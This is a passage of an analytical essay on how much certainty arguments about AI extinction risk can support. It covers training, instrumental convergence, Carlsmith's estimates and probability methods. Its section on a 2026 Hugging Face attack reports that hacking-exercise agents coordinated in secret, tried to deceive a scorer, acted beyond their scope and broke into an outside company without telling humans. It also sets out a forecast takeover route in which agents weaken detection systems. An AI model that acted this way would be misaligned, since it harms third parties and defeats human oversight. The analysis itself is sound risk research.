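Even in the ideal case, an AI that wants resources would not necessarily kill everyone. One commenter on Caplan's post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very clever AIs to be interested mainly in one another and points out that humans are much smarter than ants but have not exterminated them. Another commenter, Mark Bahner, replied that ants are useful to people, whereas an AI might not need humans and might see them as the only threat to it on Earth. Bahner's argument is stronger if the AI is vulnerable. If it is too powerful for humans to threaten, the only remaining reason to expect an attack is the value of their atoms and land.

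### What training installs

Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different inner workings could produce the same good score. One system might score well because it aims to be honest, and another because it has learned what its examiners like to hear. The two behave alike until the honest answer differs from the one examiners would approve. This is the main reason to think training doesn't reliably install the intended goals, and few researchers would deny the claim in this modest form.

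LeCun is more optimistic. He said in Seoul, as 박 reported, that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning does change behaviour a great deal, and most chatbot users have seen one decline a request. But this is evidence about how present systems answer questions, while the premise is about what a far more capable system would do in situations its training did not cover.

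Training also may not produce anything like the paperclip maximiser. The argument for disaster works best for a system that pursues one goal without limit. Turner, whose theorems seem to support the alarm, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that a trained system need not have reward as its goal. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. The result could be a collection of habits for different situations, much like a person's mixed motives. Such a system might pursue several goals moderately, possibly including people's welfare.

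Those who expect disaster can reply that companies train their agents to persist through obstacles over long tasks, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use to customers. The danger also doesn't require a perfect maximiser. A system that pursues a goal fairly steadily already has a reason to get round people who want to stop it. But most ambitious people have reasons to cheat and don't act on them, and whether a system acts on its reason likewise depends on its other goals.

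The evidence so far supports the premise as worded, with "reliably" in it. But the argument for certain disaster requires the stronger premise that training will never come close enough.

### The eight purple whales

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people misjudge the odds by comparing stories. Optimists tell hopeful stories about superintelligence and pessimists tell frightening ones, so a fair-minded listener settles on something in the middle. To show the mistake, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Writers could fill one book with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't, but that would not make the chance about even. They argue that the prediction is too specific to come true unless the dominant forces steering the world are trying to make it happen. They say much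 the same about a good outcome for people from superintelligence, because humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that counting stories is a bad method. But their example makes an exception for cases where powerful forces are trying to reach the narrow target. Nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, while AI companies put a great deal of effort into making their systems behave well. Almost no arrangement of aluminium can fly, but airliners do because engineers aim for the few arrangements that work and test what they build. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the makers of a superintelligence can neither see its goals clearly nor survive a failed test. That is a serious answer, but it relies on the claims about training and correction. If developers can aim at the target, its narrowness adds almost nothing to the case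 for certain disaster, so it can't justify that certainty on its own.

How narrow the target is also depends on what counts as hitting it. The supplement says that most directions "aren't good", while the book's title says that everyone dies. Many bad futures would still have people in them. A superintelligence that gave even slight weight to human lives might leave humanity a planet, since doing so would take very little of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny this, writing that AIs "won't care about us even a little". That claim is much stronger than the claim that developers cannot choose an AI's goals precisely, and it needs separate evidence.

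Their policy does not depend on the stronger claim. They write that someone who thought the odds were fifty-fifty would already have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

### Caplan's objection

Caplan disputed the inference as well as the premises. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group is automatically nice, humans included. He wrote that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose, and this frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. A larger role for AI in nuclear politics made him slightly less worried, because human error and passion have so often played a part there.

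Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that it would be harmless at about human intelligence and was unlikely to get much smarter, or that nobody would build one by accident. A reader named John made the sharper point that Caplan had already accepted instrumental convergence, which seems to imply that people could build a dangerous AI by accident. John was right that Caplan cannot easily hold both views, unless he also thinks that accidental AIs will be too weak to matter.

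Caplan probably did think so. On the speed of progress, he sided with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated with Yudkowsky whether an AI could go quickly from modest ability to overwhelming power. Yudkowsky's premise was only that there is a "possibility" of AIs gaining capability very rapidly or pulling far ahead. Caplan objected that this is possible in every scenario, and asked for a probability with a time frame. Yudkowsky conceded that "only probabilities matter" and said that nobody knows the timing. This concession limits the argument more than any of Caplan's other objections do. If people might be able to correct the system, the conclusion that they will all die can't be close to certain. The book's argument therefore needs a much stronger version of this premise than Yudkowsky defended in 2016.

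### Eight premises for safety

The argument for disaster needs all its premises. Reassurance comes in several separate arguments, any of which would be enough if it were sound. In the list below, each odd-numbered premise is one that supporters state, and the even-numbered one after it is what they need in order to be certain:

1. The drive to dominate is a product of evolution, and machines did not evolve.
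2. Only a system with such a drive would try to take control.
3. Engineers make dangerous technologies safe by finding failures and correcting them.
4. The failures of advanced AI will be small enough to survive and correct.
5. Institutions adopt new technology slowly, and people keep control of it as they do.
6. No system will become dangerous before it is widely adopted.
7. Many AI systems compete, and each depends on someone to pay for it.
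8. This competition will protect people as well as the competitors.

### Machines without ambition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, humans often want power because natural selection is competitive, not because they are intelligent, and a machine designed by engineers has no such history. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

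The part about evolution is largely sound, and it is a good answer to the films. A minor objection is that language models learn from text written by people who want power, and could imitate them. The main problem is the unstated premise that only a drive to dominate leads to domination. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the counterexample of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It doesn't value survival for its own sake, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. This is instrumental convergence again, and anyone who accepts it has to give up the unstated premise.

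Pinker also argues that a system brilliant enough to take over the world would not be so stupid as to misunderstand what people wanted from it. But a system can understand an instruction perfectly and still pursue something else. Pinker himself separates being clever from wanting something, which is the orthogonality thesis in plain words. By that reasoning, cleverness alone would not make a system want to obey people any more than it would make it want to dominate them. Someone would have to build in the wish to obey, so Pinker's argument depends on whether engineers can do that.

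### Safety as ordinary engineering

Huang treats AI safety as a matter for engineers. LeCun made the boldest version of this argument in Seoul, where he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. The claim depends on that condition, which is easy to miss. In his interview with Forlini, LeCun also said that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, so by his own account some of the most important developers do not yet meet the condition.

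Aviation is a fair precedent for premise 3. Flying became safe over decades, as investigators worked out why aircraft had crashed and manufacturers changed the next ones. But this process works only if the industry survives each crash and can learn from it. A reader of Caplan's post who had repaired many software faults pointed out that he had always begun by restarting the machine and restoring its files from a backup, neither of which is possible for the world.

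LeCun's point about gradual progress is the natural reply. If AI improves in small steps, weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people can study, and engineers will correct the fault before a stronger system appears. This is plausible for visible faults, but weaker for a system that behaves well because it expects to be watched, since the small failure that should warn engineers may not occur. Whether failures will give warning is an open empirical question, and those who are certain that engineering will suffice have not settled it.

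### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word is not meant to play down AI's importance.

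Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products from them, and people and firms adopting those products. Each happens at its own speed. Electricity and other general technologies changed economies only after spreading through them, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people's work to shift towards supervising AI, and control to stay mainly with people and organisations. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and they reject the scenario in which AI improves explosively over a short period.

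Slow adoption is the best supported part of this argument. A hospital or a bank can't hand its work to a new system overnight, and a system without access to hospitals, banks and power stations has less to take over. But adoption is slow because of how institutions work, so it is weak evidence about what a developer can build in its own laboratory, where it doesn't have to wait for customers. Competition may also push developers to grant their systems access before anyone has shown that it is safe. So slow adoption supports certainty only if explosive improvement is also ruled out, which people still dispute.

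Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim certainty. They write that they aim to describe the median outcome, have not tried to put probabilities on it, and do not know what comes after the period they describe. They also say they are stating a worldview, not answering every counterargument. Anyone who cites their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as proof that AI cannot destroy humanity is claiming more than they do. Their case against drastic measures is also conditional, since they argue that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

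### Competition between systems

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI, is a different person from Arvind Narayanan. In 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that the probability of doom by 2050 was "literally zero". Unlike most people who offer reassurance, he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. He argues that no single AI can take control of the future because AI is a "multiplayer game" in which many systems and companies compete, somebody has to pay for every data centre, and construction takes time. He compares the opposite view to belief in a perpetual motion machine.

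The point about construction has some force against stories in which an AI conquers the world within hours. The point about competition is weaker. In the exchange under Caplan's post, a reader suggested that a society of AIs would have its own police to stop dangerous members. Bahner asked what human police force protects squirrels. Laws among the powerful protect those who can bargain or retaliate, and protect others only if someone cares about them. A third reader answered that people do make laws to protect dogs and horses. That is true, but they do so because they are fond of those animals, so whether AIs would protect humans still depends on what the AIs value.

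Prakash Narayanan's zero is also less firm than it sounds. When Shapira first asked for his figure, he said "probably 0%" and then "maybe 5% on the high end". He gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon, and he says that all biological creatures might die. He doesn't call this doom, presumably because he expects the people to continue in another form. Someone who counted the loss of every human body as extinction would put his forecast at 5%. He also claimed that most of humanity and all economists agree with him, but their agreement wouldn't show that competitors would protect anybody.

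### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

Both sides cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside organisations investigate the agents' conduct: METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another.

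OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises. Each agent had to extract a hidden code, the "flag", from a piece of software by exploiting a particular weakness. Perhaps 30–40% of the exercises were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 used it as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

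Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer, 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords more generally, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. One of the two AI models that had taken part in the attack sorted these motives, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. Agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." A few considered telling a human, but none did.

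Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the incident as a step towards disaster. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares it with known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. Next to those, she writes, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able within six months to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. That operation could then recruit more capable models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company, by which time governments and armies may depend on those models. She calls this sequence plausible, and says the views are hers and not her fellow investigators'. Each later stage is a forecast that cannot be tested against the July evidence.

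LeCun and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, instead blame weak containment. Bessent called the attack the responsibility of OpenAI's management. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the models ran without the safeguards the company uses in its products, and that the main model was a prototype it did not intend to release.

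Even if all of that is true, the agents' conduct still needs explaining. LeCun's remark that they were doing what people had asked fits the general purpose of the exercise, but not the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specific weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Better containment would have prevented the break-in, but the agents would have been just as willing to attempt it.

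The attack bears on some premises far more than on others:

| Premise | Bearing of the incident |
|---|---|
| High intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal | Almost none; both sides already accept it |
| Nearly any goal makes resources and survival useful | Supports the part about resources; mixed on survival |
| Training does not reliably install the intended goals | Supports it, mostly from one prototype, often facing impossible tasks |
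| Almost no unintended goal leaves people alive | None |
| People cannot correct or stop the system | None for superintelligence; Hugging Face shut these agents out |
| Only a drive to dominate leads a system to seize control | Counts against it |
| AI's failures will be small enough to survive and correct | People survived this one, but an earlier repair had failed |
| No system is dangerous before wide adoption | Counts against it for harm, not for extinction |
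| Competition between systems protects people | Little; nearly all the agents were copies of one model |

The evidence on survival only partly supports Pinker and LeCun. Agents persuaded one another to run experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that the others could learn something. One judged that its own prospects were already close to nothing and that the sacrifice was "rational". Agents with a built-in urge to survive should not behave like this, which supports Pinker and LeCun's claim that AI has no such urge. But the agents did serious damage to an outside company even without one, which counts against the inference that AI lacking the urge is safe.

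The history of the message board weakens the case for certainty that engineering will suffice. Agents had used an earlier board in June. After their traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, and on 6 July it replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. The engineers who approved the restart presumably expected the repair to work, but it did not, although a later one may well work.

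As for competition, about 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal model, which the investigators call "highly persistent". The rest were copies of another OpenAI model, and they cooperated with the majority. Agents occasionally checked each other. When one asked whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, another forbade it, saying this would be manipulating a real person. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Systems from rival companies might behave differently. The need for someone to pay for an AI's computing also looks like less of a safeguard than before, because the agents launched the attack from somebody else's computing account.

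The largest gap is that Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the agents came to behave as they did. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain much of their loyalty to one another. If so, the cause may be fairly easy to remove, but it will be harder to remove if the behaviour came from training the agents to persist, because persistence makes them useful.

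### Questions for a confident speaker

A listener who has no time to write out an argument can ask the person making it three questions. The first is which premise the conclusion depends on most. Yudkowsky and Soares should point to their claims about training and correction, and Huang to his claim that failures will be survivable. A speaker who instead names a premise that opponents accept, such as that intelligence does not guarantee kindness or that evolution made humans ambitious, has not yet explained the certainty.

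The next question is what would change the speaker's mind. Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan whether he could imagine an incident, far more shocking than the Hugging Face attack, that would make doom seem real to him. He replied that he already expected much crazier things and still ruled out the death of all humans. Yudkowsky gave a better answer in 2016, at least on the speed of AI's rise. He told Caplan that he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still continuing as before two years after an AI could pass as human in any one-hour test of its abilities. It would be fair to ask him how close current systems are to passing such a test, and whether the two years have begun. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also say they have made predictions that can be used to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

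The last question is whether the speaker has answered the best objection, in a form that its supporters would recognise. Many supposed answers are about the opponents themselves. LeCun told Forlini that people in the effective altruism movement, which has long warned about AI, suffer from "paranoia", and Jordan told Cerf that the worried employees are 25 years old and naive. Neither remark addresses a premise of the opposing argument. Someone certain of safety could be asked about the coffee robot, which resists being switched off even though it doesn't want power. Someone certain of extinction could be asked why a superintelligence would not care about people even slightly, given that it learned most of what it knows from them.

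## How much certainty an argument can support

A speaker can answer such questions well and still claim too much certainty, because small doubts about separate premises add up. The five questions show how fast this happens. Write Q1 to Q5 for a yes to each of them in turn, from someone building such systems (Q1) to people failing to stop them (Q5). Then

P(disaster) = P(Q1) × P(Q2 | Q1) × P(Q3 | Q1, Q2) × P(Q4 | Q1, Q2, Q3) × P(Q5 | Q1, Q2, Q3, Q4).

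Every factor after P(Q1) is conditional on a yes to all the earlier questions. The answers may influence one another, because the multiplication rule does not require independence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. If all five factors are equal, the results are:

| Probability of each link | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 |

Someone who is 90% sure of every step should therefore think disaster only somewhat more likely than not. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, the result can't be higher than the lowest of them. A person who is 99% sure of disaster must therefore be at least 99% sure of every step, and about 99.8% sure of each if the doubt is spread evenly.

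To be nearly certain that AI is safe, someone needs only one link in the argument for danger to be close to impossible, however likely the others are. Anyone who gives four of the five links 90% each and puts the total risk below 1 in 1,000 must give the fifth less than about 0.15%. Prakash Narayanan expects self-improving AI soon, so his estimate of zero risk can't rest on the first question and must rest on a later one.

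Several moderate doubts can also produce a very low overall probability. Multiplying five steps at 25% each gives just under 1 in 1,000, though no single step looks impossible. People who make such calculations disagree about whether to trust a low number reached this way.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. He now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. He estimated the chance that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

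His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
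| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

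The two lowest figures reduce the final estimate the most. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before release, unless the systems actively deceived their testers. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering humanity.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the report's premises. Changing only the third premise from 40% to 80% would be enough to bring the total to 10.3%. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first premise nearly certain can instead set that premise to 95% and get a total of 7.5%.

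Carlsmith acknowledges that his result is unstable. When he entered the lowest and then the highest values he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are worried, and that this probably affects his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. The report is most useful for locating disagreement, because someone who rejects the 5% can point to the row they think is wrong. This is hard to do with a p(doom) given on its own.

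### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this tend to give probabilities that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his account, which Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, people don't revise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

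Yudkowsky's example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about even odds at each, or roughly 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged every stage by how strong Trump looked in 2015, even though a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than forecasters thought.

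A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog applied the method to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute that Soares heads, sets out the estimate in a critical reply:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents;
- a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned;
- a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods fail too;
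- a 40% chance that people do not shut the systems down after a near miss;
- an 80% chance that the systems can then kill or disempower everyone.

The product of the estimates is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms doubts that he changed his estimates enough to account for this.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose any given alignment method fails 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. If there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, ordinary training fails with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which matches Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. But once training has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 0.225/0.3 = 75%. The chance that the better methods also fail is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% rather than 30%, and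 the total rises from 2.6% to 6.0%. The numbers are invented, and researchers who had seen the first method fail might well work harder on the next. Still, if two stages depend on the same underlying difficulty, an estimate should not give both the same modest chance of failure without explaining why.

Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky attacked his estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. He said he had used conditional probabilities throughout, though he agreed that it is hard to update far enough on events one has only imagined. He also pointed out that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each step of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. This example supports splitting up questions in general, but it gives weaker support for doing so with superintelligence,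 because a business can count its customers at every step and correct its estimates.

Caution at each step biases the estimate of doom downward when the chain of steps leads to disaster, but upward when it leads to survival. Harms notes that to survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in each of a hundred years. Someone who knows little about the year 2093 might think 99% a reasonable chance of surviving it, and give every other year the same chance. Over a hundred years, that leaves about a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of doom.

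A listener can therefore ask for the estimate in more than one form. In an appendix, Carlsmith tried a version with three premises instead of six, and others that described how things would go well. These also gave about 5%, although he admits he was used to his original numbers by then. He also warns that a shorter argument can hide steps that all have to happen. People who skip the multiplication often overlook such steps, and a vivid story of disaster then seems more probable than any of its parts would justify.

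### More than one route to disaster

A chain gives the probability of one route to an outcome, so the total must also include the probabilities of any other routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits existential outcomes into those that come through a specified catastrophe and those that come without it, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. Leaving out the second group treats its probability as zero.

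With five independent routes at 10% each, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41.

A person can therefore find each story of doom unlikely and still have reason to worry a good deal. Harms suggests several routes that the five stages leave out: people using an obedient superintelligence as a weapon, a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, and a slow process in which humans are outcompeted. Bentham's Bulldog did consider misuse, but separately from the five stages, and gave it an 8% chance.

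The 41% figure assumes that the five routes are independent, but routes to AI disaster share many steps. Suppose that all five require superintelligence, that the chance of anyone building it is 50%, and that each route then has a 20% chance of leading to disaster. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to disaster falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5), or 34%. In the extreme case where the five routes always succeed or fail together, it is only 10%. Anyone who argues from the number of routes should say what the routes have in common.

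Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason. For instance, developers might release a dangerous system by accident, without finding it attractive. He would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, because he would be much less worried if one of them turned out false.

### Doubt about the argument itself

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what happens to a very small risk estimate when that assumption might be wrong. They were writing about physicists' assurances that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. If E is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

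P(E) = P(E | A) P(A) + P(E | not A) P(not A).

An expert's calculation gives only P(E | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

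Such flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The safety case for an American collider had a gap that nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years. The last two examples come from physics, where people can test the underlying theories. Theories about superintelligence have had no comparable test, so it would be strange to trust arguments based on them more.

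Ord and colleagues focus on very low estimates, but they note that the same doubt also lowers very high ones. Both effects are easy to calculate if the risk is 10% when the argument fails.

Suppose an argument, if sound, rules out disaster. Then P(E | A) = 0 and the remaining risk is 0.1 × P(not A). To keep this below 1 in 1,000, P(not A) must be below 1%, so the speaker must be more than 99% confident in the argument. If a sound argument would instead show that disaster is certain, the total risk is P(A) + 0.1 × (1 − P(A)), which reaches 99% only if P(A) is at least 0.89/0.9, or about 98.9%. Huang's "complete nonsense" and a claim of 99% doom therefore require nearly the same confidence that one has made no serious mistake.

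The 10% is an assumption. It matches the figure Hinton and Hubinger gave for extinction within a decade, and it is at the bottom of the 10–25% range that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports for the heads of AI companies. Armstrong (2015), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, considered it absurd to go below 10% or above 90% given how little anyone knows, though he was speaking of a serious threat rather than extinction. These are all opinions about the overall risk, but the formula uses the risk that remains if a particular argument fails, which may be higher or lower.

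The result moves with the assumption as follows:

| Risk if the argument fails | Confidence needed for "under 1 in 1,000" | Confidence needed for "99% doom" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 99% | 98.9% |
| 25% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 98.0% |

Changing the assumption hardly affects the requirement for doom, but it greatly affects the one for safety. A sceptic who thinks AI would be very unlikely to kill everyone even if the usual reassurances failed needs much less confidence in them. If the sceptic puts this background risk at 0.1%, they need no argument, because the risk is already as low as they claim. That position is coherent, but the sceptic then has to defend the low background risk. The period also matters. Huang's claim about 2030 covers only a few years, so a figure well below 10% is reasonable, and his 0% is easier to defend as a rounded number than as a literal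 one.

Using several arguments can reduce the doubt if they don't all fail for the same reason. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, gave three separate reasons not to fear black holes, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed. People who offer reassurance about AI could try the same. Suppose the argument from engineering and the argument from slow adoption each have a 10% chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, there is a 1% chance that both fail. If the risk is 10% when both fail, the total risk is 0.1%. But a sudden leap in AI's abilities would defeat both arguments at once. If that is the main reason either would fail, the chance that both fail is near 10%, and the total risk is near 1%.

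Armstrong also writes that people who put their chance of being wrong at 1 in 1,000 are wrong about 15% of the time. He gives no source for this, so it is only an illustration. With that much doubt, and the same 10% assumption, a perfectly reassuring argument leaves a risk of 1.5%, and a perfectly alarming one supports a risk estimate of 86.5%. Either figure would justify serious concern, but neither is close to certainty.

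### Uncertainty without a single probability

A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, senior fellow Andrew Lohn proposes that experts report their ignorance separately. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which a person has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the person might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four might.

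Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star, the strength of the evidence for it, and the 4/6 its Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, an established branch of mathematics. Applied to AI, the theory represents an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

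An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no room for ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. Irving's range of 10–90% could be written as [0.1, 0.1, 0.8], and a coin toss as [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Two people can agree about the evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250. In one of Lohn's examples, both have a Belief of 0.0005, but one gives 0.1% because she has a lot of evidence against catastrophe, and the other gives 25% because he has hardly any evidence either way.

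Lohn also shows how to combine two independent experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Suppose first that each is certain of the opposite for the rest, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying every pair of entries gives:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
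| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts this conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The combined Belief in catastrophe is 3% and its Plausibility is 32%.

Now suppose instead that the experts don't know about the rest, so the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Their evidence doesn't conflict, because neither has any against catastrophe. The joint ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility to 100%. The experts gave the same two percentages in both cases, but the combined Belief differs by a factor of more than ten depending on what they meant by the remainder.

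The conversion to a probability breaks down when there is no evidence on one side. For example, [0.001, 0, 0.999] becomes 100%, although the expert knows next to nothing. Dempster's rule, another standard one, divides up the conflict instead of counting it as ignorance, and in the example with conflict it gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers. Lohn recommends a different calculation for that case and acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results.

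Lohn's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the mathematics, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert who answers "weak" to both reveals that there is little evidence either way, which an answer of "50%" would hide. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, since analysts have had much more practice stating probabilities and checking them against what happened.

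## What past forecasts show about skill

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities the next day, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. So when a speaker appeals to decades of work on AI, a listener needs to know what the speaker could have learned from that work and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

### When experience leads to good judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses, whose quick decisions impressed him, while Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Certain signs must reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who looks after newborn babies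 can learn the early signs of infection, because the signs exist and the baby's condition soon shows whether she was right. Someone who picks shares may practise for thirty years and learn very little, because prices already reflect most of what the public knows. Both may feel equally sure, but Kahneman and Klein warned that this feeling is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound.

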